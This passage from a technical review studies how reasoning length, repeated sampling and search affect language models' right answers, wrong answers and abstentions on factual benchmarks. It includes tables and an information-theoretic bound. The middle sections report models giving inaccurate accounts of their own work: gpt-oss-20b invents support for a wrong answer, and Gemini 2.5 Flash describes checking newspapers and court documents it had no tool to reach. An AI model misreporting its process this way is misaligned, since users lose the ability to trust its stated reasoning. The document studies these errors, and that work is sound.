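The models did not all receive the same instructions. GPT-5 mini was not instructed to answer only when sure, but it still declined 37% of the SimpleQA questions at low effort. Claude Sonnet 4's prompt included the token budget and an instruction in capital letters to use all of it, so its instructions changed along with the budget. These differences make it risky to compare one model with another, but they don't affect comparisons of the same model at different settings, except for Claude Sonnet 4.

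Zhao and colleagues count a trend as consistent only if the figure moves by more than two points at every step. A model that gains five points at the first step and one at the second therefore has no consistent trend. This rule will put many models under "no consistent improvement" even if some extra reasoning helped them, so the sizes of the changes are more informative than the number of models in each category.

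### More answers from the same knowledge

If a model gets a question wrong at high effort but not at low effort, its low-effort response was either a correct answer or an abstention. For gpt-oss-20b, it was an abstention in 95.0% of these cases on SimpleQA and in more than 85% on the other two sets. Grok-3 mini showed the reverse, declining at high effort 93.1% of the SimpleQA questions it got wrong only at low effort. It answered the rest correctly.

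These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. A small model gets few SimpleQA questions right, so most of the questions it doesn't get wrong are ones it declines. Suppose it declines 60 of 100 questions at low effort and gets 6 right. New wrong answers at higher effort can come only from those 66 questions, and picking among them at random would draw 91% from the abstentions. The better evidence for a change in willingness to answer is that the number of answers rose while accuracy hardly did.

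GPT-5's F-score points the same way. This measure combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the answered ones. If r is the share of all questions that the model gets right and w the share it gets wrong, then

F = 2r / (1 + r + w).

When a model answers a few more questions, its F-score (F) rises if more than F/2 of the new answers are right and falls if fewer are. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's F-score stayed near 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold, so only about 26% of the additional answers were right. At low effort, 74% of its answers were right (it got 41.4% of the questions right and 14.9% wrong).

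A model that lowers its threshold for answering would produce this pattern, because the answers it previously withheld are less likely to be right than the ones it already gave. At that rate, nine more wrong answers per 100 questions come with about three more right ones, so GPT-5 gains three points under Exam Odds but loses six under Jeopardy Odds. The F-score doesn't show this loss because, at this level, it effectively deducts only about a third of a point for a wrong answer.

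A flat F-score suggests but doesn't prove that GPT-5 moved along its existing risk-coverage curve, because better recall on some questions could have offset worse judgement on others. In a further run, Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction to abstain, and GPT-5's accuracy again barely changed with reasoning effort. The other three models in that run answered most of the questions. If GPT-5 did too, the high-coverage end of its curve hardly moved.

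The study has no confidence values to show whether GPT-5 became better or worse at ranking its answers. A direct test would compare low and high effort at equal coverage, for example by encouraging the model to answer more questions at low effort.

### How a wrong answer gains support

One SimpleQA question asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AAAI, an association for AI research. The correct year is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b leaned towards 2012 and declined to answer. At high effort, it became fairly confident in 2005, which is also wrong. The longer reasoning cites a list on the association's website, which the model could not open. It also contains the claim that the fellowships began in 2001, which would rule out the correct answer.

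An error on a FRAMES question is harder to attribute to missing knowledge. The question asks for the main villain of a game that the makers of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years before it. gpt-oss-20b wrongly dated *Wonderlands* to 2024 and declined to answer at low effort. At high effort, it looked for a game from 2014 and named the wrong villain. During this longer reasoning, the model had briefly dated *Wonderlands* correctly to 2022 and matched it with the right game, *Borderlands 2* from 2012, but then dismissed the match.

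Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias and conclude that wrong answers appear earlier when the model reasons for longer. As evidence, they report that on SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's final wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort.

That is true only relative to the length of the reasoning. The reasoning at high effort was more than eight times as long, so 17% of it is about three times as many tokens as 46% of the shorter reasoning. The model therefore probably wrote more before it first named its wrong answer. More than four fifths of the high-effort reasoning came after that first mention. In the examples, the model spends much of this later text repeating the answer or inventing support for it.

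Gemini 2.5 Flash may have given more wrong answers partly because a budget of 512 tokens let it finish reasoning that a budget of 256 could cut short. When its reasoning was cut short, the model declined to answer. For example, one question asked for the amount of a bond at a Florida jail in 2006. With 256 tokens, the model ran out of tokens and declined, which could easily be mistaken for caution. With 512, its reasoning described checking newspapers and court documents, although it had no search tool, and it answered $2 million instead of the correct $3,000.

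Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely than Flash to answer when its reasoning was incomplete. At the low budget, Pro declined 25.6% of the FRAMES questions, compared with 41.2% for Flash. More reasoning could therefore correct answers that Pro was already giving. When Pro's budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the wrong answers it stopped giving were replaced by correct ones.

### Switching reasoning on

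The comparisons so far start with models that already reason a little, but Zhao and colleagues also compared six models with reasoning off and with a small amount of it on. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, "off" means the minimal effort setting, where they used an average of zero reasoning tokens. The table gives the results on SimpleQA. Selective accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly divided by the combined share answered correctly or incorrectly.

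| Model | Right, off | Right, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on | Selective accuracy, off | Selective accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% | 5% | 10% |
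| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% | 8% | 9% |

With an average of 477 reasoning tokens, GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers and far fewer wrong ones. A change in the threshold for answering can't produce both effects on its own, so GPT-5 must have become better at finding answers, choosing which ones to give, or both.

Reasoning cut the share of questions Qwen3-8B answered from 81% to 33%, while its accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. If it had declined the extra questions at random, it would have kept fewer than half of its right answers. These figures are rough because the model had so few right answers, but they suggest that reasoning helped it recognize questions it couldn't answer.

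The other models benefited less. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many more questions at about the same selective accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate on the questions it answered, but with reasoning on it was also told to use up its thinking budget, which may have encouraged it to answer.

With reasoning on, GPT-5's accuracy on FRAMES rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. To answer the Pink Floyd question, a model has to recall that Picasso died in 1973 and then find an album from that year. It may have learned both facts and still fail if it has to answer immediately. GPT-5's rate of wrong answers on FRAMES also rose with reasoning on, from 10.4% to 15.4%, because it had declined 75% of the questions with reasoning off.

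The difference between no reasoning and a little reasoning helps to reconcile these results with those of Yoon and colleagues, who found that reasoning models express their confidence more accurately than non-reasoning ones. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 got 24.5% of the questions wrong with reasoning off, 14.9% at low effort and about 24% at high effort, so the apparent effect of reasoning on wrong answers depends on which settings are compared. GPT-5 also answered more than twice as many questions correctly at high effort as it did with reasoning off.

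Yoon and colleagues also found that adding "Wait" to finished reasoning did not reliably improve calibration, which fits this account. But they measured confidence in answers that the models were required to give. A model could state its confidence accurately and still choose a poor confidence threshold for deciding whether to answer.

### The information limit

If a fact never reached the model, thinking about it for longer should not help. Zhao and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem, using four quantities. A is the true answer to a question. M is the model after training. T is the transcript, meaning everything the model writes while working on the question, including any repeated samples. R is the final response. They form a chain:

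A → M → T → R.

The true answer can influence the model only through training. After that, the model draws each token using probabilities that depend on M and the text so far, so someone who knew M exactly could calculate the probability of every possible transcript without knowing the true answer. The final response depends only on the question and the transcript, apart from some randomness.

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero when the two are independent. The data-processing inequality states that a later step in a chain can't contain more information about the start than an earlier one. For a given question, this means

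I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M).

The steps from model to transcript to response can't add information about the truth and can lose some, no matter how long the reasoning is or how many samples are drawn. Repeated sampling still reduced wrong answers in the same study, mostly through abstention.

Fano's inequality turns the limit on information into a limit on accuracy. If a question has m equally likely answers, the chance that the response fails to give the right one is at least

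1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m.

If a birthday never appeared in the training data, the model has no information about which of the 365 possible dates is right (ignoring leap years), so I(A; M) is zero. The ratio of log 2 to log 365 is about 0.12, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons.

The bound is loose. With no information, every date has one chance in 365 of being right, so the actual failure rate is at least 99.7%. If the model had learned the month but not the day, the information would be about log 12, or 2.48, and the bound would drop to 46%, but the best guess within the month would still be wrong about 97% of the time.

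An abstention also counts as a failure here, because it doesn't give the right answer. To find the minimum share of wrong answers alone, Zhao and colleagues subtract the highest possible accuracy from the share of questions answered. A model that answers 80% of such birthday questions must get at least 68% of all of them wrong. The theorem still allows a model to give no wrong answers if it answers none of the questions.

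The theorem therefore doesn't prevent longer reasoning from improving the decision to abstain. Whether a birthday appeared in the training data is a fact about the model's training, so a model can have some indication that it never learned the date even when it has no information about what the date is. For example, while reasoning, it might fail to recall any source for the date and so decline to answer. Qwen3-8B's results on SimpleQA fit this possibility, since reasoning removed many wrong answers without adding right ones.

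The theorem also doesn't show which questions have this problem. If accuracy stays flat as reasoning gets longer, the model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and fail to use it, as gpt-oss-20b did with *Borderlands 2*. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled with a few hundred tokens of reasoning, so it must have learned many answers in training that it couldn't give immediately. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction between questions limited by computation and those limited by information, and note that many questions involve both.

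Some questions are also easier to guess than a birthday. When one answer is much more likely than the rest, a model can do well without knowing the particular case. The bound for such questions uses the actual uncertainty about the answer instead of assuming that all answers are equally likely, and it becomes weak when that uncertainty is low.

Finally, the limit can't explain why longer reasoning makes some models answer more and Grok-3 mini answer less. Zhao and colleagues report these changes but leave the cause to later work. Since the direction differs between models, how each was trained is a plausible cause.

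### Adding a search tool

A search engine raises the limit by giving the model a second source of information about the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions combine several obscure clues. In one, the model must name an animated film from the 1980s. The only other clue is that the author of an article about the film shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

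Without search, the model wrote almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the largest setting as at the smallest. Its accuracy did not change, and its wrong-answer ratio rose by more than ten points. With search, extra compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the wrong-answer ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%.

When GPT-5 mini could search, extra compute raised the share of questions it answered only from 58% to 61%, but raised the accuracy of those answers from 71% to 87%. A greater willingness to answer can't explain the gain in accuracy. But in this setting extra compute allows more searches as well as more reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that compute helps when it brings in evidence, but not how much of the gain came from reasoning about that evidence.

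### Later models and AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes results for many newer models on a benchmark of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score adds a point for each right answer and deducts one for each wrong one, as Jeopardy Odds do. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

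The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. Multiplying this rate by the share of all questions that the model did not get right gives the wrong-answer ratio. In the launch results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort both got 39% of the questions right, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so their wrong-answer ratios were about 39% and 49%.

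Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results include several models at more than one setting. The table's third and fourth columns are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate.

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 28.1% | 62.0% | 9.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5, low | 37.4% | 47.5% | 15.1% | 75.8% |
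| GPT-5, medium | 38.9% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5, high | 40.7% | 48.7% | 10.6% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 18.2% | 72.3% | 9.5% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 24.0% | 41.1% | 34.9% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low | 47.1% | 44.9% | 8.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 55.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 90.9% |

The definition of hallucination rate matters because the rate can rise even when a model's answers improve. At high effort, Gemini 3 Pro gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, yet its hallucination rate rose by six points. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, and the second number fell by a larger proportion than the first.

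GPT-5 showed the same pattern as in the study by Zhao and colleagues, but more weakly. A little reasoning removed many wrong answers, and more reasoning brought a few back. Between low and high effort, it gained 193 right answers and 77 wrong ones, which improves the total score if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses less than about 2.5. Wrong answers rose much less than the nine percentage points on SimpleQA, perhaps because GPT-5 already answered more of these questions at low effort. It declined or partly answered only 15% of them, compared with 44% on SimpleQA, where it was told to answer only when sure.

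For GPT-5 mini, the exchange was much worse. Going from medium to high effort added 105 right answers and 489 wrong ones.

The results cover eleven models at two or more reasoning levels, excluding settings with reasoning off or minimal. All eleven declined or partly answered a smaller share of questions at their highest level than at their lowest, and all except Gemini 3 Pro had a higher wrong-answer ratio. This is broader evidence that longer reasoning usually makes models more willing to answer, though the eleven come from only a few developers.

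Again, turning reasoning on had a different effect from lengthening it, at least for some Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 got about 22% of the questions right with reasoning on or off, but reasoning cut its wrong-answer ratio from 32% to 22%. For Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning raised accuracy from 41% to 46% and cut the wrong-answer ratio from 45% to 32%. On SimpleQA, however, Zhao and colleagues had found that reasoning increased Sonnet 4's wrong answers. Both the questions and the prompts differed, and the instruction to use every thinking token may partly explain the conflicting results.

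The strongest models of 2026 get similar results at their highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right at "xhigh" effort and 56% at high. In its later *AA-Omniscience* results, GPT-6 Astra's net score was 43 at xhigh and 44 at high.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with a net score of 64 at high effort, 65 at xhigh and 67 at max, and accuracy of 77%, 78% and 79%. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy shows that the model answered about 13% of questions wrong at high and xhigh, and 12% at max. Here, with more reasoning, the model gave slightly more right answers and no visible increase in wrong ones.

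Fable 5.2 declines so few questions that its hallucination rate at max effort is still about 57%. The lowest rate in the same results is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. But Fable 5.2's readiness to answer is suitable only when the penalty for mistakes is modest. Under High-Stakes Odds, its 12 wrong answers per 100 questions would lose 240 points, while its right answers would earn 79.

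## Repeated sampling and agreement between answers

With repeated sampling, a system asks the model the same question k times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. Agreement is the largest group's share of the k answers. If agreement is below a threshold, the system abstains; otherwise, it gives that group's answer.

Measuring agreement requires only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. It needs no training, although choosing a good threshold still takes some questions with known answers. The main drawback is that ten samples take about ten times as many output tokens as one.

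### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting among samples to make models more accurate, not to help them abstain. They showed a model a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning and sampled 40 responses to each question. They then discarded the reasoning and kept the final answers a₁ to a₄₀. Their method, self-consistency, returns the answer a with the largest count

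Σ 1(aᵢ = a),

where each term is 1 if sample i gave that answer and 0 otherwise. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right when it wrote a single response with randomness off, and 74.4% with the vote.

The idea is that correct solutions can use different steps but must reach the same answer, while incorrect solutions tend to reach different answers. For example, two solutions to a problem about selling eggs may reach $18 by different steps, while a third that contains a mistake will probably reach another figure. If this holds, agreement should also be a sign of correctness. Wang and colleagues compare it to a person becoming more confident when several ways of thinking lead to the same result.

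They also tried weighting each vote by its response's average token probability. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.1%, because the model gave nearly equal probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. The probability of a single solution therefore added little information to the count of answers.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Agreement is harder to measure for free text than for numbers because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Suppose a model answers "Who was the first US president?" ten times. It writes "George Washington" four times, "Washington" three times, "It was George Washington" twice and "John Adams" once. Agreement is 40% if software compares the exact strings, but 90% if it groups the answers by meaning.

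In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a smaller language model trained to recognize implication. "Paris" and "a French city" would go in different groups, because only the first implies the second. When the researchers checked 300 of the model's judgements by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% on a reading test. Grouping adds little computation, because the smaller model is fast and each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each group.

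From the groups, Kuhn and colleagues calculate the semantic entropy,

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where the sum runs over the groups c and p(c) is the probability of giving an answer with that meaning. If token probabilities are unavailable, the group's share of the samples can stand in for p(c). For the ten answers about the president, the four different strings have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and an entropy of 1.28. After grouping, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give log 10, or 2.30. The system abstains when the entropy is too high.

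Entropy and agreement can rank questions differently. If ten samples split six to four between two answers, agreement is 60% and the entropy is 0.67. If six samples agree and the other four all differ, agreement is still 60% but the entropy is 1.23. By entropy, the second case is less certain, although its leading answer is ahead of the next by five samples rather than two.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method with ten samples on 30 combinations of model and dataset, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The method's average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a probe trained on labelled answers. The version that only counts samples did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities.

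Some of the remaining errors come from grouping answers by meaning. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The software treated these as different meanings and marked a correct answer as unreliable. Whether the exact day matters depends on what the user wants to know.

Long answers need to be split into claims before they are checked for agreement, because two accurate biographies of the same person can mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of these answers, averaged over the questions, detected false claims better than asking the model whether the claim was true. This method takes many more calls to the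 model than checking a short answer does.

### An early comparison on ambiguous questions

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared repeated sampling with token probabilities on questions that people had typed into Google. Many of these are ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Where does the new fallout game take place?" depends on which game is new. For the ambiguous set, the prompt encouraged the model to write down an interpretation before answering, and an answer counted as right if it fitted any accepted interpretation.

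The repetition score is the share of ten samples that match the answer the model gives without random sampling. The table shows results for PaLM and for Flan-PaLM, a version trained further to follow instructions. The last two columns give the largest coverage at which at least 80% of the released answers were right.

| Model and questions | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, repetition | Coverage, token probability | Coverage, repetition |
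|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, clear | 0.84 | 0.83 | 44% | 45% |
| PaLM, ambiguous | 0.73 | 0.82 | 17% | 26% |
| Flan-PaLM, clear | 0.83 | 0.80 | 71% | 71% |
| Flan-PaLM, ambiguous | 0.70 | 0.79 | 27% | 53% |

On clear questions, taking ten samples was barely better than using the probability of a single answer. On ambiguous ones, repeated sampling let Flan-PaLM answer nearly twice as many questions at the same accuracy. One reason is that different readings of a question produce different answers, so the samples disagree. But Cole and colleagues note that the written interpretations also made some responses longer, which makes their token probabilities harder to compare. This difficulty may explain some of the gap.

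In *Selectively Answering Visual Questions* (2024), sampling beat token probabilities by more than ten points on most measures when text models answered questions about pictures using captions. Neither method was clearly better when models saw the pictures themselves.

### The value of more samples

Suppose the system releases an answer when at least 80% of the samples agree on it, and let p be the probability that the model gives that answer on any one attempt. The chance that at least m of k samples give it is

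Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, with the sum running from j = m to k.

For p = 0.9 and five samples, this is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or 0.92. The table compares five samples with 20.

| Probability of the answer on one attempt | At least 4 of 5 | At least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 0.6% |

With five samples, an answer that the model gives only half the time still passes the threshold on nearly one question in five. With 20 samples, it almost never does. Extra samples help much less when p, the probability that the model gives the answer, is close to the threshold, because the measured share of samples that agree can still fall on either side by chance. The typical error in that share is √(p(1 − p)/k) for k samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

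Cole and colleagues found diminishing returns from drawing more samples. On ambiguous questions, the AUROC of PaLM's repetition score was 0.77 with three samples, 0.80 with five and 0.82 with ten.

A small number of samples also limits the available thresholds. With five samples, agreement can be 80% or 100% but nothing in between, so any threshold above 80% requires all five to agree. Under High-Stakes Odds, an answer needs a 20/21 chance of being right, so the system would need at least 21 samples to meet the threshold with one disagreeing. This assumes that agreement equals the chance of being right, which it may not.

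Voting also changes the answers themselves. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%. A vote among five samples is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 25 is right 85% of the time. If the two probabilities are reversed, the vote is right 32% of the time with five samples and 15% with 25. More samples make the vote more likely to return the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Overall accuracy can therefore stay flat while many individual answers change.

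### Answers that are consistently wrong

The probabilities in the table are the same whether the answer is right or wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9, an 80% threshold releases it 92% of the time with five samples and 96% of the time with 20. Agreement only estimates how consistent the model is, so even an operator who knew p exactly from unlimited samples would not know whether the answer was correct. Yax and colleagues found medical questions of this kind, on which models reliably chose the same wrong option.

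Farquhar and colleagues use the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes names KRAS G12D. They acknowledge that semantic entropy can detect this kind of error, but not a misconception the model learned from its training data or a reasoning mistake it makes every time.

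Their AUROC of 0.79 includes errors of every kind, and they conclude that a large share of those errors were arbitrary. This inference is reasonable for the models they tested, which were not trained to reason at length. It may not hold for later models, and the share of arbitrary errors probably differs by subject.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, sampled four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic five times on each of 130 prompts and measured the entropy of the final answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though GPT-4o made so few mistakes that its true AUROC could be between 0.51 and 0.77. The AUROC varied more between types of task. It was 0.96 for prompts with a rule that software could check, such as writing a sentence without digits. It was 0.68 on school mathematics and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions,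 where the models probably often repeated the same mistake.

Arana and colleagues also report that semantic entropy was no better than their simpler measure. But their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match after tidying the format, which makes the two measures almost identical. So the comparison doesn't show that grouping by meaning is unnecessary for free text.

Language models make both consistent and inconsistent errors in everyday use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions. In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent. The chatbots also sometimes presented outdated figures as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A model that learned an old figure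 in training may well repeat it in every sample, which would make agreement high even though the answer is out of date.

### Fifteen samples on factual questions

Zhao and colleagues tested repeated sampling on five of the models from their study of longer reasoning. They used questions from SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, drew 1, 5, 10 or 15 samples per question, and took a majority vote.

Accuracy changed little with more samples. o3-mini answered no more questions correctly with 15 samples than with one. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained about one percentage point by the fifth sample and nothing after that. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, four points, using 15 times the compute.

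The wrong-answer ratio fell for all five models, by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. With 15 samples, each model either abstained on or correctly answered some of the questions it had got wrong with one. The next table shows the share of those questions on which it abstained.

| Model | SimpleQA | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 86% |
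| o3-mini | 80% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 99% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93% | 99% |

Most of the wrong answers turned into abstentions, except with Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Gemini may be able to answer more of those questions correctly, or that a Google model may suit questions that resemble search queries.

They set no agreement threshold, so the abstentions must come from the models' own "I don't know" responses. They don't explain how they count these responses, but the results make sense if "I don't know" counts as one more candidate answer. Voting would then favour abstention more than a single sample does, because abstentions all count together while wrong guesses are split among different answers. Suppose five of 15 samples are "I don't know" and the other ten give wrong dates, none of them more than four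 times. A single sample would give a wrong date two times out of three, but the vote returns "I don't know".

The same rule can withhold a correct answer. If eight samples are "I don't know" and the other seven give the correct date, the system abstains. An operator could instead leave the abstentions out of the vote and use their share as a separate warning. The experiment doesn't test a threshold on agreement, which could also withhold answers that won with only four or five votes.

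Even so, the vote did more than make the models more reluctant to answer. With a single response at low effort, GPT-5 mini got 22% of the SimpleQA questions right and 41% wrong. Voting cut the wrong answers by eight points. Declining at random would have needed to remove about four points of right answers to achieve the same cut, but accuracy rose slightly. The samples therefore contained information about which answers to withhold, and majority voting used some of it.

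By contrast, longer reasoning had increased this model's wrong answers while using a similar number of tokens, about 3,300 per question at high effort compared with about 4,500 for fifteen samples at low effort. The contrast was the same for o3-mini.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is an exception, because longer reasoning also reduced its wrong answers. Fifteen ordinary samples reduced them only a little more, but used roughly 8,000 tokens instead of 1,580. These comparisons are approximate, because Zhao and colleagues did not design the two experiments to use the same number of tokens. They also leave out waiting time, which favors sampling because the samples can run in parallel.

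### Combining agreement with stated confidence

A reasoning model may consider and reject several answers within a single response. This could make further samples less informative, since the first already reflects some of the model's uncertainty. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, 2026) tested this on three open reasoning models, using 17 sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. They generated ten responses to each question, each with a stated confidence, and repeatedly drew smaller sets from the ten to estimate the AUROC for different numbers of samples.

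They compared agreement with the average confidence stated in the samples that gave the winning answer, and with an equal mix of the two:

combined score = ½ × agreement + ½ × average stated confidence.

If two samples give the same answer with confidences of 0.90 and 0.80, agreement is 1, the average confidence is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. If two samples disagree, agreement is 0.5 and the system picks one of the answers at random. If the chosen answer has a confidence of 0.90, the combined score is 0.70.

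The table gives the average AUROC over the three models.

| Signal and number of samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement, 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement, 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Combined, 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Combined, 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

On average, the combined score ranked answers better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Going from two to eight samples improved the combined score's ranking by about four points in mathematics and two in other domains.

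This is unusually clean evidence that extra compute can improve the decision to abstain. When two samples disagree and the system picks one at random, its answer is, on average, right exactly as often as a single sample. The gain from one sample to two therefore can't come from more correct answers. With five or eight samples, the vote may also improve the answers, so the later gains are harder to interpret.

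The two signals work well together partly because stated confidence can rank the many questions on which two samples agree. Agreement between two samples can't do this because it has only two possible values. Del and colleagues got nearly the same AUROC for a wide range of weights on the two signals. They also found that the signals became more alike as the number of samples grew, which is consistent with the shrinking benefit of further samples.

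The pattern in the averages has exceptions. On law questions, agreement alone over eight samples had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.65 for agreement and stated confidence combined over two samples, because stated confidence was little better than chance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, eight stated confidences narrowly beat the two-sample combination. One third of the mathematics average comes from 60 AIME problems, on which a single stated confidence from gpt-oss-20b had an AUROC of 0.58, with a standard error of 0.21.

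The prompt for stated confidence, which told the models to reflect on their certainty, may also have exaggerated the gain in mathematics. In a separate comparison, a plainer prompt raised the single-sample AUROC in mathematics from 0.69 to 0.73, still far below the 0.84 for two samples combined. Having the model reread and judge its reasoning in a second pass achieved at most 0.74, so another full sample was a better use of the compute.

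Del and colleagues also compared high and low effort in gpt-oss-20b using the same total number of tokens. Agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort on mathematics, physics and psychology questions. One reason is that high-effort responses are longer, so the same number of tokens yields fewer of them. Long reasoning may also lead a model to give the same answer each time, right or wrong, which would leave less disagreement to detect. The comparison covers only how well agreement ranks the answers, so high effort could still be the better choice if it produces enough additional right answers.

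One response may contain some of the information that sampling provides. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) scores a single chain of reasoning by comparing the amount of hedging in it with the amount of verification. The score's AUROC rose from 0.77 for a model with 4 billion parameters to 0.84 for one with 120 billion, and the score was competitive with semantic entropy at every size. An operator who can read the model's reasoning may therefore need fewer samples, but many commercial models don't expose it.

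### Errors that only repetition reveals

Most tests ask each question once, so they can't distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that nearly always does. If a model is right on 97% of attempts and its errors are independent, it gets four attempts in a row right only 89% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind test built around this problem. The test contains 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three variations that have different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

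The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistent score, 92.4%. Some of the smaller, faster models fell much further, and the lowest consistent score among the 12 models the paper highlights was 18.6%.

These figures don't represent easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four attempts. They also looked for failures that would seem absurd to a person. The test therefore shows that such errors exist in the strongest models, but not how often an ordinary user would see them.

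All five leading models scored 100% when a family of prompts counted as solved after at least one success, so they could do every kind of task in the test. When a model answers the same prompt correctly on most attempts and wrongly on a few, voting can correct the mistake, and disagreement between the answers is a sign that some are wrong. But a model could also solve three prompts in a family every time and always fail the fourth. Repeating the fourth prompt would produce the same wrong answer each time. Rewording it might expose the error, as long as the new version has the same correct answer.

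Longer reasoning is a poor substitute for these checks when a question involves pictures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the test, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

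## Questions that have no definite answer

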